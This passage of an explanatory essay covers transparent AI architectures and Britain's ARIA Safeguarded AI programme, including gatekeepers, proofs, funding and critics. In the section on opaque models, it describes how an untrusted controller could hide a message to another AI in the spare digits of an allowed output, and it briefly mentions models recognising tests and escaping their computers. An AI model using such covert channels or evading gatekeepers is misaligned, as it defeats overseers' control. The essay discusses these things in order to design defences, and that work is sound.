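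These models lost little accuracy, if any. On the X-rays, the best of them did slightly better than an ordinary network. When identifying 200 species of birds, the best one got about 80% right, two or three percentage points below an ordinary network. The bigger drawback was the extra labour, because people had to label the features in the training pictures as well as the final answers.

The bottleneck can also leak, because its scores are numbers rather than yes-or-no answers. A score of 0.71 for "red wing" instead of 0.70 might carry extra information about the species. A reader would see only a statement about wings and miss what the rest of the network was using it for.

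Guide Labs, an American start-up, has applied a similar idea to language. In February 2026 it released Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. Much of its calculation passes through concepts, some labelled by people in advance and others that emerged during training. A separate pathway carries information that the concepts don't capture. The company says the model achieves about 90% of the capability of existing models and needs less training data.

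If that figure holds up, the loss in capability is modest for a model large enough to be useful. But the figure comes from the seller, and the missing tenth may matter a great deal if it includes the hardest tasks, which customers pay most for. Steerling-8B is built so that people can inspect which concepts contributed to an answer, but this doesn't establish how it will answer the next question, and the model carries no guarantee about its behaviour.

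### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI tried a more radical design, forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, and a single weight may contribute to many unrelated tasks. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained sparse transformers on Python code. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

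The researchers then chose 20 simple tasks and looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could perform each one. At the same level of performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. One task, ending a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that had opened it, used a circuit with nine connections. One unit detected a quotation mark, another recorded whether it was single or double, and the attention mechanism copied that record to the end of the text. The model could still do a task when the researchers froze everything outside its circuit at its average value, but performance collapsed when they disabled only the circuit.

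Another circuit counted how deeply lists were nested, so that the model would close them with the right number of brackets. It did this by averaging a signal over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Inspection revealed a flaw that random tests might have missed, but understanding the mechanism did not make the model's answers reliable.

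The interpreted circuits were also favourable examples. Gao and colleagues chose three because they looked simple, and spent about a day studying each by hand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that people could also explain a substantial fraction of the individual non-zero weights, which was not true of ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Computer chips multiply full grids of numbers efficiently but gain little from zeros scattered through the grid. At that rate, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion, and each answer would also be more expensive.

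Better software could reduce the gap, and larger sparse models were both more capable and easier to read. But the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think the design is unlikely ever to match frontier models. They hope to build readable models about as capable as GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and use them to help understand opaque ones. Toward that goal, they trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate between the two. When they changed the sparse model's record of which kind of quotation mark was in use and passed the change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other kind.

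### Turning understanding into proof

Compact proofs are meant to use what researchers learn from inspecting a model to guarantee how well it performs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained tiny transformers to pick the largest number in a short list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. A computer can try them all and calculate the model's exact accuracy, but this soon becomes impossible as the lists get longer.

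An analyst who understands the model can make the proof much shorter. If the model compares numbers in pairs, for example, the analyst might need to check only 64 × 64, or 4,096, pairs and then show that the results combine correctly. But the shorter proof guarantees only a minimum accuracy, which may be well below the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues found that a better understanding of the model gave a shorter proof or a higher guaranteed accuracy. This makes proof a useful test of an explanation, because a plausible but mistaken account of the model won't support a strong guarantee.

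The method has the same problem as interval bounds. A trained network contains many small irregularities that don't fit the explanation. In practice they largely cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all add up. Over many layers, this allowance can become so large that the proof guarantees nothing. The transformers in the study had one layer each, while large language models have dozens.

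### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants to give up an AI system's autonomy rather than its speed or accuracy. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system called Scientist AI that would have no goals of its own and would not act in the world. One part would generate theories that explain the available data. The other would answer questions by weighing those theories and giving probabilities. Supporters hope it could help scientists, and eventually help people build more powerful AI safely.

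The Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail for AI agents, which could themselves remain opaque. Suppose an agent running a company's computers proposes to delete an old database, and the Scientist AI estimates a 2% chance that this would cause serious harm. If the company accepts at most a 0.1% chance, the system blocks the deletion.

Bengio and colleagues call the design "trustworthy and safe by design", but this describes an aim. Their argument depends on a training objective whose best possible solution gives the right probabilities. Real training stops short of that solution, so the estimates could be wrong, most likely about unfamiliar actions, for which there is little data. Someone also has to define harm, and the researchers concede that nobody seems able to state the difference between right and wrong behaviour formally without listing every case. Asking for a probability instead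 of a proof makes that problem more manageable but doesn't remove it.

The capability penalty also depends on how people use the system. A company that wants an agent to book travel or write software gets little from a model that only answers questions. If the company used Scientist AI as a guardrail, it could keep its agent, though the guardrail would require extra computing and would sometimes block useful actions. Companies seem much more likely to adopt it in that role.

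In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, to develop the idea, with about $30 million from philanthropic donors. The 2025 paper is a research plan without equations or a working system, so it does not measure the penalty, and there is no figure to compare with those for sparse models or concept bottlenecks.

### How the funding compares

LawZero's $30 million in starting money is large for a project of this kind but tiny by industry standards. The Information reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, or about $37 million a day. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because early research needs less computing than a commercial model. But at a hundred times the usual cost, $30 million would pay for a sparse model only about as capable as an ordinary one that cost $300,000 to train.

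Philanthropists have been cautious about alternative designs. Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, listed 21 research areas in its call for technical AI safety proposals, *TAIS RFP* (2025). One was "more transparent architectures", but the funder warned that it would set a high bar for these proposals and advised applicants to choose another area if they could. It wrote that the topic had "exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability" and admitted that it might lack the expertise to tell good proposals from bad ones. Any project it funded in this area would eventually have to produce a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, which was a demanding condition for some of the designs it had in mind, even though Pythia-70m has only 70 million parameters.

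The caution is understandable, but waiting would probably make a transparent design more expensive to subsidise. Ordinary transformers already have specialised chips, software and trained engineers, and in Arthur's model each new investment in them raises the subsidy that a competing design would need.

Governments could create demand as well as pay for research. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes grants, prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone develops it. It also recommends that federal agencies prefer interpretable AI for high-stakes work and count a system's opacity as part of its cost.

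Such a preference would require a way to rank systems by how well people understand them, which the memo concedes is currently difficult. Without one, the policy could run into the same problem as the Ada mandate, under which officials often lacked the knowledge to judge who deserved an exception. Sellers might also meet the requirement with explanations that please buyers but reveal little, which some of the methods DARPA funded could produce. Asking for evidence about one narrow property, such as whether the system can reveal a patient's records, would be less ambitious but easier to check.

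### Whether to work on the dominant models instead

Many safety researchers think that the search for alternatives is a distraction. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's reasoning in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They find it plausible that very powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They write that some approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time, so they concentrate on measures that developers can quickly add to models they already know how to build, such as better training, monitoring and limits on what a model can access.

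If the most transparent language models need a hundred times as much computing power as opaque ones, as the evidence on sparse transformers suggests, a company that adopted them would fall far behind and lose its customers to a rival with opaque models. Safety methods for those opaque models would then matter more than anything the careful company had done. The history of Japan's project supports the same conclusion, since hardly anyone used its machines even though they were readable in principle.

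One reply is that measures for existing models may not be ready either. The Federation of American Scientists' memo cites an industry estimate that reliably understanding how AI models work internally could take five to ten years. Monitoring and testing can start sooner, but they give weaker assurance, which may weaken further as models get better at recognising tests. If both routes are uncertain, it makes sense to fund both, and a small share of the industry's budget would multiply what the alternatives now receive.

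Bengio and colleagues argue instead that when a risk is extreme and nobody knows how likely it is, society should proceed cautiously rather than accept the fastest design as given. This principle is reasonable, but applying it requires someone with the power to slow the fastest companies, and a research grant does not provide that power.

An alternative can be useful without replacing the dominant models. A guardrail can check an opaque agent's actions, which is the idea behind Britain's Safeguarded AI programme. Simple rules can take over decisions about bail or credit while language models continue to write emails. A sparse model too slow to sell can still show researchers what to look for in a fast one, provided the two work in similar ways. The shared mistake with brackets suggests that they sometimes do, but this evidence comes from small models and one simple task.

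## Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The most direct attempt so far to move AI toward a more verifiable design comes from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research it thinks would not happen otherwise. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. ARIA wanted to show that powerful AI could be profitable under mathematical guarantees, and then to build agreement that it should be deployed only under such guarantees. Within two years ARIA had set aside the second aim and cancelled much of the work planned for the first. It now mainly funds tools that help AI prove things about software.

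### A gatekeeper for a power grid

The programme grew out of a three-part framework set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024). A world model describes the AI system's environment mathematically. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the AI's proposed output would meet the specification in the world model. A gatekeeper combines the three and lets the output take effect only if it passes the check.

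Balancing electricity grids was one of the first uses ARIA considered. Suppose that a small island has a gas plant, a wind farm and a battery. Engineers know that demand over the next hour will be between 90 and 110 MW, that the wind farm will supply between 10 and 30 MW and that the battery can add up to 15 MW. These ranges are the world model. The specification is that supply must never fall short of demand. An AI controller chooses the gas plant's output, g. In the worst case demand is 110 MW and the wind supplies only 10 MW, so the verifier requires

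g + 10 + 15 ≥ 110,

which means that g must be at least 85. If the controller proposes 80 MW to save fuel, the gatekeeper refuses, and the controller has to try again.

The model has to include every level of demand and wind that could occur, as Astrée's ranges do for flight-control software, but it does not have to predict either exactly. If the engineers are less sure about the wind and widen its range to between 0 and 30 MW, the gas plant has to run at 95 MW, and the island burns more fuel every hour to guard against a calm that may not happen. If they keep the narrower range and a storm forces the turbines to shut down, the gas plant and the battery supply 100 MW between them. The island could then be 10 MW short even though the proof was correct.

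*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, proposed two defences against such a mistake. A monitor would compare incoming measurements with the model. If they disagreed, a simpler backup controller, with stronger guarantees but worse performance, would take over. On the island, this would work only if the gas plant could increase its output in time to prevent a blackout.

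Most real specifications would have to use probabilities. Dalrymple's example limits the chance that an AI controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. A blackout that the controller caused would count toward that limit, but not one that a broken cable would have caused anyway.

A real grid also changes from second to second, so a proof has to cover a long series of steps. Dalrymple wanted AI to search for certificates, meaning evidence that is hard to find but easy to check. For example, Britain's grid runs at 50 cycles a second, and a controller has to correct any deviation, x. Suppose that each second a neural network removes between a tenth and a half of the deviation, though nobody can say exactly how much. After one second at most 0.9x is left, so x² falls to at most 0.81x², and over time the deviation shrinks toward zero. The certificate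 is x², which a program can check in an instant without knowing how the network works. For a whole grid, the right formula would be far more complicated, and finding it might take an enormous search.

Large AI models would also help experts write the world model and the specification. Developers would adapt the large models into smaller networks that are easier to verify. The ideal gatekeeper would prove an upper limit on an action's risk, whereas Bengio's Scientist AI would estimate it. But Dalrymple soon widened the plan to allow some methods whose estimates are guaranteed to approach the right answer only as computing power increases indefinitely.

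### The plan to prevent a race

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas, each meant to refute a sceptical claim. The first claim was that nobody can define real-world safety in precise mathematical terms. ARIA would answer it with tools that let experts who are not mathematicians write models and specifications. The second was that an AI system trained to meet a specification would not be competitive, so the machine-learning area would build a controller, at least in simulation, that had proven safety bounds and still outperformed uncertified rivals. The third was that nobody would use such a system even if it worked, so the applications area would get an organisation to run one in its ordinary business.

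Dalrymple did not expect users of these narrow systems to give up capability. He wrote that a system's safety matters only if people will accept the system as a substitute for less safe ones, and he looked for uses where customers were already avoiding AI because it was unreliable. He expected the loss of capability to come later, when governments agreed to do without unconstrained AI.

To explain why they might agree, he used a simple model from game theory. Suppose two rival powers can either race to deploy superhuman AI or wait and use it only behind gatekeepers. With invented payoffs, each gets 40 if both race, because a race may end in disaster. If only one races, it gets 60 and the other gets 0. If both wait, their payoffs depend on how long the safe route takes and how much useful AI it provides along the way.

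If waiting is worth only 30 to each, both prefer to race and have no reason to negotiate. If it is worth 50, both would be better off waiting, but each could gain by breaking an agreement to wait. If it is worth 80, neither gains by racing while the other waits, so an agreement could hold.

Dalrymple guessed that people in 2024 thought the safe route would take 30 years and meanwhile provide 3% of the value of unconstrained AI. He hoped that a successful programme would change those estimates to 13 years and 6%, which in his model was enough to make an agreement rational.

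Even on his assumptions, the agreement would be fragile. In the example, a power that expects its rival to race should race too, because 40 is better than 0. Each side would therefore need a reliable way to check what the other was doing. At 6%, the participants would also give up 94% of what unconstrained AI could earn for more than a decade. Governments might accept this if they were convinced that the alternative was catastrophe, but a demonstration on a power grid would provide little evidence of how likely catastrophe was. ARIA could only pay for research and had no power over the companies building the most capable models, nearly all of them outside Britain.

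### The end of the machine-learning award

ARIA had planned to give £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, to a single non-profit for the machine-learning work. A first phase supported up to five teams for three and a half months while they wrote full proposals, according to the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* site. ARIA cancelled the competition in November 2025, close to the deadline for those proposals.

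Dalrymple gave the reasons in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that commercial models would soon acquire many of the necessary skills without a dedicated team, and that ARIA would probably have rejected all the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once when Dalrymple mentioned this, and the chief executive agreed.

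The money went to the tools instead. Later events support that decision, at least for proofs. Within a year, Claude had written machine-checked proofs for 123 software libraries, and a specialised British team with £18 million would have struggled to keep up. Japan's ICOT had faced a similar problem, but it had already built its logic machines when ordinary chips caught up with them.

The cancelled award, however, was also meant to develop ways of training controllers that are easy to verify. Commercial AI companies have much less reason to do that work. A better general model may help engineers write the training software, but somebody still has to build the controller and compare it with the system a grid operator already uses.

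Dalrymple also hoped that AI companies would train their models on ARIA's tools, which the programme releases openly. A proof checker would give the models feedback that is much harder to cheat than a set of tests. If the companies did this, proofs would become easier for everybody to produce. But this training could also make opaque models more capable, so it is unclear how much it would favour verifiable AI.

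### From power grids to cybersecurity

ARIA had already paid nine teams for early work on applications (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in medicine supply and built mathematical models of how drugs reach patients. ARIA had planned a second competition for physical systems like these but cancelled it in early 2026. It let the existing projects finish and made cybersecurity its main application.

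According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the original plan relied on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. If companies had kept their most dangerous models away from the public, gatekeepers could have let people benefit from them more safely. ARIA concluded that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis. When anyone can use a powerful model through a chat window, a gatekeeper around the copy that runs a power grid does not stop an attacker from using another copy to break into the grid's computers. Verified software on those computers might keep the attacker out.

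Dalrymple then became the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it since before its launch, became director. By then ARIA's chief executive was Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, the DARPA programme that protected a helicopter with verified software. The new direction closely resembles HACMS, but Dalrymple had proposed a verified firewall for power grids and water systems before Fisher took over, so her arrival does not explain it.

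In May 2026, Ammann confirmed in the programme's second thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that ARIA had given up on the original route to safety. She wrote that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become "less likely", so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. ARIA also renumbered its technical areas, so "Technical Area 2" means machine learning in the first thesis and applications in the second.

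Existing proof software mostly serves people who work on one file at a time. ARIA wants a shared database where many AI agents can develop models, specifications and proofs at once, and which can reject changes that lack a valid proof. Ammann compares the underlying theory to the relational model of 1970, the mathematical idea behind most modern databases. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theorists aim to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the new languages. Several of their projects had closed by September 2026 and others were still running.

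ARIA is also funding ways to help people examine the specifications and assumptions behind the proofs, for example by showing a grid engineer an unexpected situation that the current rules would allow. This may prove to be the most valuable part of the toolkit, because checking specifications is now the bottleneck.

By October 2026 ARIA had chosen eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets ranged from the containment of AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices. The call for proposals had closed only in July, so the teams had little time to produce results. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes how one of the projects, Keystone, plans to verify the software that delivers language models' answers to customers. Many customers' requests may pass through the same chip, and a mistake in the software could let one customer see another's data or block everybody's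 access. Keystone could rule out such mistakes, but a verified server would still deliver a dangerous answer from the model.

ARIA has since invited more applications. Its *Funding opportunities* lists a £20 million call that will give three to six teams roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. They will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack what they build. The attacks are useful because they can expose untested assumptions in a proof. ARIA also offers help to get the software adopted. But it is not a lead customer the way RATP was for the B method, and phone makers and AI companies remain free to keep their unverified code.

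### Can anyone model the world?

Critics doubted the original plan long before ARIA changed it. In the most detailed objection, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argued that proofs apply to symbols, while the most serious dangers from AI involve people, living things and other parts of the physical world that nobody can model precisely.

Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped to land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed that bugs would not make the program fail, but it did not guarantee a successful landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributed about a fifth of the risk on Mars missions to software. Since about half of all Mars missions have failed, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only to about 40%.

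Biology is much harder. A paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro suggested that machines for making DNA could come with proofs that they would not produce anything dangerous. Dickson replied that predicting what a new virus would do might require simulating an entire human body, which has about 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

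Ammann has answered that a safety proof does not need a precise prediction. A new virus cannot infect anyone unless one of its proteins can get it into a human cell, so a model might only need to check how the virus's proteins interact with proteins on the cell's surface. If none of them could get the virus into a cell, the machine could safely make the sequence. The check would also block some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells too.

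This makes the calculation much smaller but does not cover every danger. DNA can also encode a toxin, which may harm people without infecting their cells. A cautious model gives a sound guarantee only if it includes every important way things can go wrong, and nobody has a complete list of these for biology.

Omohundro, who also helped write the framework paper, offered a simpler solution. A committee of biologists would approve a list of safe sequences, and the machine would be provably unable to make anything else. This proposal is much more convincing because engineers would have to verify only the machine, and the committee would still judge which DNA is safe. The drawback is that researchers would have to wait for approval of each new sequence.

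Dickson also pointed out that a buyer cannot easily tell whether a machine matches the one described in the proof, since it might have a defective part or a secret modification. Ammann suggests that cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware could tie a proof to a particular system, but her 2026 thesis still lists this problem among the programme's open challenges.

It is easier to prove things about power grids than about viruses, because people designed the grids, engineers have good models of them, and instruments measure them constantly. Dalrymple had limited the first applications to fields with a solid scientific basis and reasonably predictable behaviour. Ammann goes further and accepts that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify which answers are safe. So Dickson's objection does not rule out a gatekeeper for a grid, but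 it gives strong reason to doubt that gatekeepers could ever have covered most of what people use AI for.

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs. He thought most of the difficulty lay in models and specifications, and he did not expect AI to help with those soon. The evidence since then mostly supports him. AI has produced millions of lines of proof about software, whose behaviour people can describe exactly, but nobody has published a comparable guarantee about an AI system used in a hospital or a city.

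### Opaque models and useful tools

In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds raised different objections. The first was that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Computers also round numbers, so in most programming languages 0.1 plus 0.2 comes to slightly more than 0.3. A proof that treats a model's numbers as exact may therefore not apply to the program that runs.

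Ammann largely agrees, but the framework does not require anyone to verify a large model. The guarantee concerns what happens in the world model, which might contain a few small networks. Omohundro adds that a large model may calculate its answer in any way, provided that it also supplies a proof.

An untrusted model could still misuse the choices that a gatekeeper leaves open. On the island, the controller may set the gas plant to any output from 85 MW upward. It could choose 87.3141 MW and use the extra digits to send a message to another AI system. To prevent this, Ammann would require a proof that the answer is the only acceptable one. If the specification asks for the cheapest safe setting, that setting is 85 MW, and the controller can only supply it or decline. But a programming task or a delivery problem can have many acceptable solutions. For such tasks, Ammann would limit the number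 of choices instead, which would weaken the guarantee.

Hatfield-Dodds also objected that somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly which dangers they face and how each could arise. Ammann replied that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least lets outsiders see them. This is an advantage on an electricity grid, where an engineer can look at an assumed wind output of 10 to 30 MW and say that it is wrong. The advantage shrinks as the model grows, because a mistake in a million lines of assumptions may be as hard to find as one in the original system.

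The last objection was to a proposal from some supporters of formal methods, who want people to use AI to write verified software instead of building generally capable AI systems. Hatfield-Dodds doubted that conventional software could match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also thought that an AI limited to giving advice would not stay limited, because anybody could repeatedly ask it for the next action and feed its answers to a robot.

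Omohundro answers that nobody needs to give up machine learning, because a powerful model without goals of its own could solve any problem that people state formally. His answer does not explain how to stop a company from connecting the same model to a robot without a gatekeeper. He would rely partly on verified hardware that limits what AI systems can run, but he concedes that the period before such hardware exists is the most dangerous.

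The cancelled machine-learning work would have provided the best evidence on this question. If a verified controller had run a simulated grid more cheaply and reliably than an unverified one, operators would have had a reason to choose it without being told to. Nobody yet knows whether a gatekeeper would reduce capability, or by how much.

Both critics approve of something close to what ARIA now does. Dickson thinks verifying the code that runs power plants and water works is worthwhile. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to develop verified software, but says this is no substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. Better software security makes it harder for criminals to use a model to attack a hospital, for thieves to steal a model from its developer, and for a model to break out of the computer it runs on. It does not help much when an AI system misuses access that people have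 deliberately given it.

### Failure or adaptation?

ARIA's change of direction was both an adaptation and a failure. The agency adapted its spending well. It noticed that commercial models were overtaking a planned project, dropped the project before paying for it, and moved the funds to tools that become more useful as those models improve. Public programmes seldom change course so quickly. The new work also has a more realistic route to adoption, because a developer can replace a piece of insecure software with a verified version without waiting for an international agreement.

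The original theory of change failed for a reason that has little to do with how well ARIA managed the programme. Dalrymple needed several years to show that guaranteed AI could be profitable, and the rival technology kept advancing during that time. While the first tools were still being developed, companies had already publicly released more powerful models than he had expected, and governments had not agreed to make companies use gatekeepers. A successful power grid demonstration in 2027 would have come too late to change that, and £59 million was never likely to outweigh the commercial reasons for releasing the models.

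ARIA could still have run a smaller version of the experiment. Better commercial models should have made a gatekeeper for a grid or a medicine supply chain cheaper to build, and the result would have been informative even without an international agreement. The second thesis allows for this. Ammann describes physical control systems as a later goal and says there may be another call for applications in 2027. But the programme is due to end that December, which leaves little time to build a system, persuade an operator to use it and find out whether the operator keeps it once ARIA stops paying.
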